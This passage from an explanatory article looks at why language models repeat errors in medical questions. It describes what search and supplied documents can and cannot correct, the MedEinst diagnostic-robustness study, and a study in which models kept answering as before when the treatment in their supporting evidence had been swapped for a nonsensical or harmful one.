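Asking a different model may not help. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because their training data overlapped.

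### What search and source documents can fix

Search should help most when a model lacks a fact that someone has published. A model that never learned a researcher's birthday could find it on the researcher's web page. Search can also find a document that states a condition the user left out, and models handle prerequisites much better when the text they are given mentions them. But if people seldom write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, search results will seldom include it. And a search for an altered riddle will probably return the original, with its famous answer.

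The *MedEinst* study gives some evidence about search, but it doesn't isolate the effect, which would require switching only the search on and off. The researchers built a system around Qwen3-32B that looks up medical literature in PubMed, compares it with the patient's symptoms and checks what evidence is missing. When the model alone diagnosed the original case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis for the altered case 43% of the time. This fell to 38% with the search and checks, and to 34% after the researchers added lessons from thousands of practice cases. The share of case pairs with both diagnoses right rose from 12% to 20% and then to 24%.

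Documents supplied with a question can also mislead a model. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) took medical questions and their supporting evidence and replaced the treatment in both with a different one, which was sometimes nonsensical or harmful. When given the altered evidence, models answered much as they had about the original treatment. Users usually want a model to follow the evidence, but here that meant an absurd treatment did not make the models doubtful enough to change their answers.

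A user who opens a cited document can check the facts in an answer and judge whether the source is sound. In the tramadol case, the cited rule would have been genuine, so a doctor could have found the mistake only by comparing the rule's limit of 30 with the patient's 52.
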